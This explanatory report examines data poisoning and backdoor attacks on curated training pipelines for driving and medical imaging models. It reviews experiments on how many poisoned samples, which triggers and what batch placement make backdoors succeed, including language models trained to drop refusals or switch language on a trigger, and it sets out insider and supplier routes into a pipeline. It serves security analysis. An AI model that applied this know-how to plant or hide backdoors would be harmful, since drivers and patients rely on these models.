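# Data poisoning attacks on curated and audited training pipelines in driving and medical perception

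## What is a poisoning attack, and what is a curated pipeline?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Someone adds or alters a small part of that data, and the trained model then behaves in a way its developer never intended. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Much of the later work concerns backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, an object or a signal. On every other input, the model works as it should.

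Carmakers and medical software makers both depend on perception models, which turn sensor data or scans into objects, lanes, segments or findings. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how a vehicle's sensors capture the scene, software cleans and aligns their readings, and learned models then detect, classify and track what is there. For example, the perception component described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes in camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time and outputs objects and their meaning. A medical perception model takes an X-ray or a CT scan and marks a suspected tumour.

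Both industries mostly get their training data through a curated pipeline, in which the developer takes data from known sources and selects, labels and checks it before use. Poisoning experiments, however, usually assume an attacker who can already write to the training set. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that researchers tend to assume the attacker has access to more of the training data than companies allow.

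### How poisoned samples teach a second rule

A perception model is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training set consists of samples, each pairing an input x (such as a camera image) with a label y for what the image shows. The model produces a guess F(x), a loss function L measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of the losses. The model learns whatever patterns reduce that sum, without anyone specifying what a stop sign looks like.

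Suppose an attacker slips in some pictures of stop signs that carry a yellow sticker, with the label "speed limit". The sum now has two parts:

total loss = Σ L(F(x), y) over the clean samples + Σ L(F(x′), y′) over the poisoned samples

Here x′ is an image with the sticker and y′ is the label the attacker wants. Because the clean samples carry no sticker, the model can learn that a sticker means "speed limit" and shrink the second sum while barely changing the first. The training algorithm treats this pattern like any other, much as it would if the country really had a rare kind of speed-limit sign.

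The sticker comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the experiment that started the field. It used a public dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The researchers pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower onto copies of training images and relabelled the stop signs in them as speed-limit signs. Each sticker was roughly the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign. The detector trained with the yellow square then classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It was 94.2% for the bomb and 93.7% for the flower. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, was 89.3% with the yellow square, against 90.0% for a detector without a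 backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Covering part of the sign explains only a small part of the sticker's effect. In a companion test, the yellow square lowered the unpoisoned detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the accuracy of a detector backdoored to give any wrong answer fell to 1.3%. With the bomb as trigger, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, but the average over the three classes fell only to 87.1%. A developer who compared the classes one by one might well have become suspicious.

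*BadNets* also assumed a very powerful attacker, a dishonest contractor who runs the customer's whole training job and may change the training settings as well as the data. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to change those settings to make some of the attacks work. They did not report how many poisoned samples they used for the road signs. The experiment therefore showed that a network can hold a hidden rule alongside its ordinary ones, but not how easily an outsider could put one there.

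The size of a poisoning attack can be measured in two ways. A poisoned sample is a training example whose content, label or both an attacker has altered, or one the attacker has added. The poison count is the number of such samples, and the poison rate is their share of the whole training set. In one set-up in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020), pictures of other flowers with a trigger added replaced 10% of the daisies in a flower dataset. That came to 71 images, or 1.8% of the training set. (In that paper, "poison-rate" refers to the 10%, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.) If the dataset grew a hundredfold and the attacker still had 71 images, the rate would fall to about 0.018%. Whether a backdoor's success depends on the count or the rate therefore matters a great deal for large datasets.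 In language models, about 250 poisoned documents have been enough.

### Labels that look wrong and labels that look right

The stickered stop signs are an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the label is visibly wrong for the sample. Anyone who opens the file can see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In clean-label poisoning, the label looks right. An attacker might put the sticker on correctly labelled speed-limit signs and blur or distort the signs slightly, so that the sticker is easier to learn from than the sign itself. If the same sticker later appears on a stop sign, the model may tend to classify it as a speed limit.

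NIST considers the clean-label attacker more realistic, because people who contribute data often have no control over its labels, and notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned samples. In a curated pipeline, a hospital may supply scans to a company whose own radiologists label them, so the hospital can influence only the scans. An annotation supplier, an outside company that labels data for the model's developer, can influence only the labels.

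Backdoors also differ from poisoning that merely lowers accuracy. A saboteur who flips labels at random, or adds junk, wants the model to become useless. NIST observes that this may take a large share of the training data and that the usual performance metrics normally reveal it, since accuracy falls across the board. A backdoor leaves those metrics nearly alone. Truong and colleagues tested their poisoned models on clean and on partly poisoned validation images and found so small a gap that they doubted whether a developer would notice anything from performance. An ordinary validation set contains no triggers, so a high score on it is compatible with a backdoor and with none. (A third variety, targeted poisoning, makes the model fail on a few inputs chosen in advance and needs no trigger.)

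Gupta and Passerone classify attacks on a vehicle's vision system by whether they target the data, the model or the input. A sticker that fools a model trained on untampered data targets only the input, so it is not a poisoning attack. A backdoor attack starts by poisoning the training data, then relies on a trigger in the input after the model is trained.

### A sample's way through the pipeline

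The table follows two samples from recording to retraining. The driving column uses the kind of pipeline that *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2025) describes. The medical column uses an invented example in which a company trains a model to mark nodules on lung scans.

| Stage | Driving | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A test car records a junction with cameras, radar and lidar | A partner hospital exports a chest CT scan and removes the patient's name |
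| Selection | Software picks the clip because the dataset is short of junctions at night | The company keeps the scan because it has few from that make of scanner |
| Labelling | An annotation supplier draws boxes around cars, signs and pedestrians | A radiologist outlines each nodule |
| Quality review | An automatic checker flags doubtful boxes and a person looks at them | A second radiologist reads the scan, and a third settles disagreements |
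| Storage | The developer files the clip under a dataset version | The company files the scan and its outlines in a restricted archive |
| Training | A detector learns from that version | A model pretrained on other images learns from the scans |
| Validation | Engineers test the detector on streets absent from the training set | Engineers test the model on scans from a hospital that supplied no training data |
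| Release | The carmaker sends the model to its fleet | Hospitals install the software |
| Retraining | Cars send back scenes the model got wrong, and the developer relabels them | Radiologists' corrections and scans from new hospitals go into the next version |

In practice, models do part of the labelling in driving because labelling millions of frames by hand costs too much, and Abbaspour and colleagues use further models to search the resulting labels for errors. The last stage in the table also feeds back into the first ones. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel: the developer collects cases where a deployed model failed, has them relabelled, then retrains and redeploys the model. Each cycle gives an attacker another chance to insert samples, though the retraining may also weaken a backdoor that is already planted.

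The poisoning literature usually pays too little attention to how developers select training data. A recording that the developer never selects does not affect what the model learns, so someone who tampers with raw data cannot count on the developer using all of it. But developers look for rare scenes, so a tampered recording of a rare scene is more likely to be selected than its share of the raw footage would suggest.

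Labelling produces many honest mistakes. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and identified 18 recurring types of annotation error. These include wrong classes (one expert described annotators disagreeing over what is a car, a truck or a van) and limited review and logging. A dirty label planted by an attacker is therefore somewhat harder to detect among the accidental errors.

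The automotive rules for this process grew out of safety engineering. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, prescribes a dataset lifecycle from requirements to maintenance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes its goal as finding dataset insufficiencies that could affect safety. Missing night scenes count as an insufficiency, but a few hundred carefully poisoned images may look like good data by the same measures.

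### Licence, provenance, integrity and audit

Four kinds of assurance tend to run together when a company says that its data is trustworthy.

A licence gives a developer the legal right to use a supplier's data. It has no bearing on what the files contain, so a supplier can grant a valid licence to a poisoned dataset.

Provenance is the record of where a sample came from and who has handled or changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies, advises developers to log the path that data takes through a system, partly so that they can find the source of maliciously modified data. An adviser at the American Hospital Association called the guidance a "must-read" for health care leaders. Provenance helps investigators after a discovery and may deter suppliers who don't want to be identified. It does not prove that the content is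 true, and the guidance gives the same caution about content credentials, which are signed records of origin.

Integrity, in the narrow sense, means that data has not changed since a given point. Developers usually check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. NSA also quotes a broader definition, in which integrity is the degree to which data deserves trust because of its origin and history. The two senses are easy to confuse, but a hash checks only the first. If a developer hashes a stored scan on Monday, comparing hashes later will show whether anyone has altered the scan since then, but not whether it was already poisoned.

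An audit is a check of records or of samples. An auditor who reviews contracts, access logs and sign-offs learns whether people followed the procedure. An auditor who compares images with their labels may find a stop sign with a sticker on it, but only if the poisoned images are among those checked and the auditor thinks a sticker is worth reporting.

Integrity checks protect against anyone who tampers with the data after it is hashed. Provenance records help indirectly, because attackers risk being traced. A licence does not protect against malice. If an authorised supplier or an employee adds bad samples before the data is hashed, only an examination of the content itself has a direct chance of catching them, and it has to look for deliberate manipulation as well as mistakes.

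### Four conditions for an attack

To plant and use a backdoor in a curated pipeline, an attacker needs four things to go right. The poisoned samples must enter the pipeline, they must survive its checks, the model must learn the backdoor from them, and the trigger must reach the deployed model. Since each step depends on the ones before it, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(enter) × P(survive, having entered) × P(learned, having survived) × P(trigger arrives, once learned)

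Most published figures describe the learning step. *BadNets* assumed that the poison would enter the training data, because its attacker ran the training and had no reviewers to get past. Its 90.3% figure applies to a model that has already learned from the poison and an image that already carries the sticker. Reading that figure as the chance that such an attack would succeed against a carmaker assumes that the other three factors equal one, when they could be small. But an attacker may try more than once, and a pipeline that retrains every few weeks gives them many opportunities, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds can be much higher than the chance for a single attempt.

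People easily forget that a backdoor attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input, because doing so in a laboratory takes no effort. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data, and Grosse and colleagues also list the ability to submit inputs to the finished model as a requirement. This is not very difficult on the road, where anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign, although the camera still has to see it at a workable distance and angle. In a hospital, the attacker needs access to the scan through the scanner, the image archive or the patient. A trigger that already occurs in patients, such as a particular implant, would remove the need for access, but it would probably also occur in the validation scans, where the backdoor would show up as a cluster of unexplained errors.

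## How many poisoned samples does a backdoor need?

Whether a model learns a backdoor depends partly on the number of poisoned samples in its training set. Researchers long reported this number as a share of the dataset, called the poison rate, which implies that a large dataset dilutes the poison. Recent experiments, especially the one with 250 documents in language models, suggest that the count matters much more than the rate. The count needed varies widely for image classifiers, however. In one experiment 20 images were enough, while in another about 2,000 were too few.

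### 250 documents in language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

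Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. Training on these documents was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, without first adapting the model to a particular task. They measured perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate visibly degraded text.

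Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker was assumed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of this length.

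There is probably no sharp boundary between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. In the curves published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the two largest models started to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the training set contained 250 or 500 in total. The runs with only 100 may therefore have ended just before the backdoor took hold. The smallest model was the hardest to poison, needing 150 or more documents. With 250, its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the other models.

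That difference makes the main result harder to interpret. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and in the main comparison the models and their datasets grew together. The number of poisoned samples needed may look constant partly because two effects cancel out: more clean text makes the backdoor harder to learn, and a larger model makes it easier. The runs with half and double the text separate these effects, but only over a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

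Fine-tuning experiments better isolate the effect of dataset size, because the model stays the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned samples, raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German on a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Even 90 samples are less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

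They also fitted equations to these results. For the Llama runs, with n samples in the dataset and a poison count of β, the best simple fit was:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For an 80% success rate, this equation gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required count grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, n. In the equation for pretraining, it doesn't depend on n at all. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. The slow growth is more believable than the specific counts, which are not very reliable. For GPT-3.5-turbo, their formula predicts 80% success with about 32 poisoned samples in 1,000, but the actual runs needed at least 50.

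### Batches, order and later clean training

Models train in steps, updating their parameters after each batch of samples. Souly and colleagues tested whether the way poisoned samples are spread across batches matters. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and taught it the switch to German. Poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and the model received a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The overall poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

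The backdoor required more poisoned samples when many of them were packed into each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, and that the amount of poison in each update matters little. In a companion test with batches made up entirely of poison, the model learned the backdoor after four batches. At 1,024 samples a batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned samples, far more than 250, though for a different backdoor. Four batches were enough whether the model had first trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

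In fine-tuning, the order mattered more. Poison spread evenly through the run worked best. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, which spreads the poison this way, so an attacker doesn't need to control the order. Poison at the start mostly failed because the clean samples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked with 100 samples or more, but not if the developer was tapering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), as developers often do. The learning rate had a large effect in general. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples GPT-3.5-turbo needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90.

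Clean data also weakens a backdoor after training. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, and the attack's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers found no simple pattern. In Llama, 100,000 clean samples after the poison brought the success rate close to zero. Training directly against the bad behaviour worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. To do this, a developer would need to guess the bad behaviour but not the trigger.

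When a developer retrains regularly, a backdoor may fade if each new version continues from the last one on fresh clean data. But if the developer retrains from scratch on the whole archive, the model learns the backdoor again, because the poisoned samples are still in the archive and are again spread evenly through the run. A larger archive would offer little protection if the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their proportion.

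Souly and colleagues tested only text, and their pretraining experiments covered only two simple behaviours. Anthropic notes that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing code with hidden flaws. It adds that the main difficulty for real attackers is getting their material into the training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

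### 300 images in 50,000 and in 3 million

Carlini and Terzis (2021) found something similar with images in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, on 3 million captioned pictures from the web. They added a checkered patch covering about 0.5% of the image to 300 of the pictures and gave those pictures captions about another object. When they used the trained model as a classifier, it assigned about half of the images with the patch to the attacker's class.

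They then shrank the dataset in steps to 50,000 pictures while keeping the 300 poisoned ones, which raised the poison rate from 0.01% to 0.6%. The backdoor was about equally strong throughout. To save computing, they measured strength by how similar the model's internal representations of different patched images were, which tracks the success rate but isn't identical to it. With only 75 poisoned pictures, the backdoor stayed strong up to a million pictures and weakened at 2 and 3 million. So the dataset's size matters when the number of poisoned samples is near the minimum, but has little effect when it is well above it. This fits the slow growth in the equations of Souly and colleagues.

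Carlini and Terzis also tested models of different sizes. One with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it on only some runs, and one with 30 million always did. A small network designed to run on modest hardware might therefore be harder to poison than a large one, but the evidence is weak.

Other image experiments have succeeded with fewer than 250 poisoned samples, so neither 250 nor 300 is a fixed minimum. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. They poisoned between 23 and 150 images in two datasets of larger pictures. The mean attack success rate across all their settings was 96.3%. They chose which images to poison so that those few covered the variety of the whole dataset. This requires an attacker who can see all the clean data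 and change labels freely. A hospital or an annotation supplier normally sees only its own part of the data and would probably need more samples.

The same number of poisoned images can produce a reliable backdoor or almost none, depending on the trigger. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored image classifiers at poison rates from 0.5% to 2%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest rate is 250 images. With 250 poisoned images and a patch 4% as wide as the image, the attack on one network succeeded about 10% of the time when the patch was black, and nearly 90% when it was white and in a different corner. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, patches in the corners mostly failed even at 2%, or about 2,000 images, while patches in the middle worked. These networks kept most of their pretrained parameters frozen, which probably made them harder to poison.

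### Trading trigger strength against poison rate

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, derived the trade-off between trigger strength and poison rate in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data has two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in some direction (the trigger) and relabels them as the other class. A trigger is strong if it moves the input far compared with the ordinary variation between samples. For an image, that would usually mean a larger or higher-contrast patch.

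The answer depends on whether the model learns its own features, which are the quantities it computes from the raw input before making a decision. Suppose first that they are fixed, and training only decides how much weight each one gets. The poisoned points tilt those weights towards the trigger, by an amount proportional to π × α. An input with the trigger lies a distance α along the same direction, so its total push towards the wrong class is:

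push with fixed features ∝ (πα) × α = πα²

As the amount of poison π shrinks, the trigger strength α must grow as π^(−1/2) to keep the same effect. For example, with a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong.

Modern networks usually adapt their features to the data. Seddik and Seddik represent this with a single artificial neuron that can also respond to the square of the input along one direction, and they set that direction to match the trigger. (When they let the neuron find the direction by ordinary training, it came fairly close.) The poison now creates a small trigger detector. Its sensitivity is proportional to πα², and its response to a triggered input contains another factor of α²:

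push with learned features ∝ (πα²) × α² = πα⁴

Here α only has to grow as π^(−1/4), and a hundredth of the poison calls for a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

If the poison count stays fixed while the dataset grows 20 times larger, about the ratio between the largest and smallest models of Souly and colleagues, the poison rate falls to a twentieth. The trigger must then be √20 ≈ 4.5 times stronger with fixed features, or 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times stronger with learned features, so the required strength still grows with dataset size, but only weakly.

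The theory also gives weaker support for a constant count than it first appears to, because attackers can't always strengthen the trigger. If α stays the same, keeping πα⁴ the same requires π to stay the same too, so a dataset 20 times larger needs 20 times as many poisoned samples. Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism behind the findings of Souly and colleagues, who used the same trigger phrase at every size and did not need more poisoned documents. The two results are compatible only if that trigger was much stronger than it needed to be. In the theory, the effect levels off when πα⁴ is very large, so dividing it by 20 weakens the attack only slightly. A phrase that never occurs in ordinary text could well be that strong, but a sticker on a distant road sign probably isn't.

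Another possible explanation is that the theory models only a single neuron, which minimises the average error and has little capacity to treat a few odd samples separately. A large network has millions of spare parameters and can often fit nearly every sample, including rare ones, so their share of the total matters less.

The theory explains well why clean accuracy barely changes. The poison shifts the boundary between the two classes by an amount proportional to the poisoning rate π. A few more members of one class are then misclassified, but about as many members of the other class become correctly classified, so average accuracy hardly changes. The remaining loss is proportional to π², which is one in a million when π is one in a thousand. Each class's own accuracy shifts in proportion to π, but at very low rates the shift would be hard to tell from chance.

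Seddik and Seddik confirmed both exponents on simulated data with the statistical properties of three image datasets. With π at 1% and a fairly weak trigger on data modelled on handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 97% with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. But they tested only values of π between 1% and 36%, so applying the exponents to a rate of 0.02% is a long extrapolation. Abad and colleagues provide some support from real image classifiers, where they found that trigger size mattered more than the poison rate. In one case, with the poison rate held at 1%, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image raised the success rate from 40% to over 90%. When they froze all the feature layers of AlexNet, an older image network, the success rate dropped to nearly zero. Other networks with mostly frozen features did learn the backdoor, so freezing is not a dependable defence.

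### A failure at 0.1%, and targets that resist

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported an apparent counterexample to the idea that only the number of poisoned samples matters, not the poison rate, in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. To test a defence called CleanSight, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, with three kinds of trigger. A visible patch succeeded 98.8% of the time at a poison rate of 10% and every time at 1%, but none of the three triggers ever worked at 0.1%.

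But their fine-tuning set held only 3,000 samples, so a rate of 0.1% is about three poisoned samples and 1% is about 30. The failure fits a minimum count between three and 30 as well as it fits a minimum rate, so it is weak evidence against Souly and colleagues. The results for the subtlest trigger are harder to fit to a simple rule. It succeeded 37% of the time with about 300 poisoned samples and 57% with about 30. Evidently, more poisoned samples do not reliably make an attack more successful, even with the same trigger and model.

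An average success rate can also hide many failures. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. They tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 plane images misclassified as each of the other nine classes, using a poison rate of 1% (500 images). The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked every time in 59% of cases and less than 40% of the time in 17%.

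Images that a clean model classified correctly throughout its training were the hardest to attack. For pictures of dogs, the gap between easy and hard targets widened as the poisoning rate fell. At a rate of 1%, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on both. At 0.1%, or 50 images, it succeeded 66% of the time on easy targets and 26% on hard ones. Xu and colleagues left out backdoors because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger, so these figures don't directly apply to them. The figures still suggest caution about average success rates. A backdoor with a 90% success rate might fail on most of the clear, close-up stop signs and work on the blurry ones, which would matter to both attackers and safety engineers.

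### What 250 samples amount to in a curated dataset

Curated datasets are far smaller than the text language models are trained on, so the same number of poisoned samples makes up a much larger share. The last two columns of the table show the trigger strength needed with 250 poisoned samples, calculated from Seddik and Seddik's exponents and scaled so that the value for the smallest dataset is 1.

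| Training set | 20 poisoned samples | 250 poisoned samples | Trigger strength, fixed features | Trigger strength, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scans | 0.4% | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 images | 0.02% | 0.25% (1 in 400) | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 million images | 0.002% | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) | 14 | 3.8 |

In a set of 5,000 scans, 250 poisoned images would be 5% of the data. That is a lot as either a count or a rate, so it hardly matters here which of the two determines whether a backdoor works. Some have claimed that 250 images are enough in radiology, but that is a question for the medical experiments. The attacker's difficulty is supplying that many. Someone at a hospital that contributed 1,000 of the scans would have to alter a quarter of them, and a reviewer who looked at even a few dozen of that hospital's scans would almost certainly see some of the altered ones. If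 20 well-chosen scans were enough, the attacker would need to alter only 2% of the hospital's contribution.

In a dataset of a million driving images, by contrast, an attacker could easily hide 250 poisoned ones, and one test car could record that many in an afternoon. This is also the size at which it matters most whether a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned images or a constant share of the dataset. If the number is nearly constant, 250 images may be enough for a million just as they are for 5,000. If the share is constant, the same attack would need 50,000.

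### From documents to boxes and masks

Of the vision experiments above, only Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while the dataset changed size, and their model learned from captions. None of the experiments tested this with a detector, which draws boxes around objects, or with a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Perception differs from text in several ways that could raise or lower the number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs.

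Training on the same data repeatedly probably lowers the number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs. Language models typically train on most of their pretraining text about once, and Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a single pass through the data. Vision models usually train on their data many times. Carlini and Terzis used 30 passes, and Abad and colleagues used 20. Over 30 passes, 250 poisoned images are used 7,500 times. The clean images repeat just as often, so the poisoning rate stays the same, but if a backdoor needs a certain number of updates that include poison, more passes provide more of them. This may partly explain why 20 images were enough on CIFAR-10. However, a model trained repeatedly on the same few images can memorise them instead of learning the trigger they share.

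Developers also randomly crop, flip, rotate or recolour images during training to help the model handle variety. This augmentation can crop out or distort a trigger. The closest evidence on its effect comes from Carlini and Terzis, who compared a patch that was always in the same corner with one in random positions. With 75 poisoned images, the fixed patch produced a backdoor and the randomly placed one produced almost none. With several hundred, random placement produced the stronger backdoor, and it worked wherever the patch appeared. Augmentation might similarly raise the number of samples an attacker needs but make the backdoor more robust once there are enough. That robustness would matter on the road, where a sticker's position in the camera image varies.

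Unlike a trigger phrase in text, which is identical every time it appears, a physical trigger looks different depending on the distance, angle, weather and camera. The poisoned samples have to cover that range, or the model will learn a trigger that works only under the conditions in which the attacker took the pictures.

Box and mask labels change what counts as one sample. A street scene may contain 30 labelled objects. An attacker who relabels one of them has poisoned the image, but the other 29 labels are still correct and supply most of the training signal. An attacker could also alter ten signs in one image to get more effect from each poisoned sample. With masks, the poisoned share of the signal can be much smaller. A nodule ten pixels across covers about 0.03% of a 512 by 512 pixel scan slice, so erasing its outline changes very little of what the model learns from that slice. Developers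 often give extra weight to the pixels of rare findings so that the model doesn't ignore them, which would help an attacker who wants to add false nodules more than one who wants to hide real ones.

Driving data comes as video, so a camera that takes ten pictures a second records 250 nearly identical ones in 25 seconds. Yang and colleagues got better results by choosing varied images than with any other selection method they tried, which suggests that near-duplicates help an attacker much less than the same number of different scenes. The number of separate poisoned scenes is therefore probably a better measure of a driving attack than the number of frames. Neighbouring slices of one CT scan are also similar, so the number of patients would probably be a better measure there than the number of slices.

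## Who can get data into a curated pipeline, and has anyone done it?

An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor has to get poisoned samples into the training set, even if the attack needs only a few. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, and 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data. Another 6.6% said that the data was public, and the rest either controlled access or skipped the question. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, and only 4.7% of respondents, about 13 people, let outsiders reach both.

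Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with a review of published attacks. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers and 13 of the 16 poisoning papers, the researchers had altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few companies got between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Most got either a large part of it that way or little to none. Poisoning 10% of a million driving images would mean altering 100,000 of them. Newer experiments have weakened the objection that an attacker would need to control too much data. If 250 poisoned images are enough, a company that takes 1% of its million images from an exposed source takes 10,000, which is 40 times as many as an attacker needs.

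About 25 of the respondents (9.2%) worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and about 42 (15.5%) worked in healthcare. Grosse and colleagues did not compare access by industry, and the groups were probably too small to do so. At the survey's average rate, one person in automotive and two in healthcare would have met the conditions for a backdoor. A third of all respondents worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and carmakers are rarely that small.

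The survey's biggest gap is insiders, such as an engineer who maintains the dataset or a staff radiologist, because its question covered only third-party access. An annotation supplier is a third party, but a respondent whose supplier logs in with a password would probably have answered "under access control". In a curated pipeline, these people handle the data every day. The 71.6% mainly measures how many companies block access by strangers.

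Closed training datasets can also include public data. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% got more than half of their data from public sources. Companies with more AI experience tended to rely less on public data.

### Routes into the pipeline

The table lists the people and places through which poisoned samples could enter. The numbers of samples are rough estimates.

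| Route | Attacker controls | Samples within reach | Likely trace | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the developer | Content and label | The whole dataset | Access logs | Argued for only |
| Clinician | Label, through the report | About 250 scans a week | Name on each report | Argued for only |
| Annotation supplier | Label | Hundreds for an annotator, far more for a manager | Annotator's account | One practitioner's report of sabotage |
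| Contributing hospital or other data partner | Content, sometimes label | Its own share of the data | Contract and supplier records | Argued for only |
| Public dataset | Content, often label | Up to the whole dataset | Uploader's account, if that | Researchers tested access but planted no poison |
| Compromised storage | Content and label | The whole archive | Access logs, changed hashes | Argued for only |
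| Compromised data logger | Content | One car's recordings | Little, if it happens before hashing | Argued for only |
| Staged scene | Content | A few frames per passing car | The object and the footage of it | Argued for only |

An employee with write access is the most capable of these attackers. They can change an image and its label together, they know which checks the data will go through, and they may be able to edit the logs. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues that standard safeguards would miss both insiders and people who use a trusted developer's name or credentials to change a dataset in a public repository. It gives no test or real case for either claim, but both are plausible because restricting edits to authorised people does not stop an attacker who is authorised or passes as someone who is.

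A clinician has much less freedom. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day could falsify 250 reports in a week, but those reports also go to the doctors who treat the patients. So the attacker would have to harm patients for a week, under their own name, to plant a backdoor in software that might come out two years later. If the developer has its own radiologists outline the nodules again, the false reports may not reach the training set.

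People who work for an annotation supplier see the images but normally can't change them, so an annotator couldn't edit a sticker onto a stop sign. They would need a trigger that already occurs in the images, such as a common roadside advert, and would have to mislabel the signs near it. Suppliers usually split a project among many workers, so one annotator might see only a fraction of the images with that advert. A manager, or an intruder in the supplier's labelling software, could access all of them. In either case, honest labelling errors would make the deliberate ones somewhat harder to spot.

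This route also has the closest thing to a real case. Grosse and colleagues mention that practitioners had already reported poisoning in an earlier survey. In one report, staff labelling training data at a partner company saw automation as a threat and either dragged out the work or spoiled it on purpose, which made the models worse. But the report is anonymous, and it describes deliberately bad labels with no hidden trigger.

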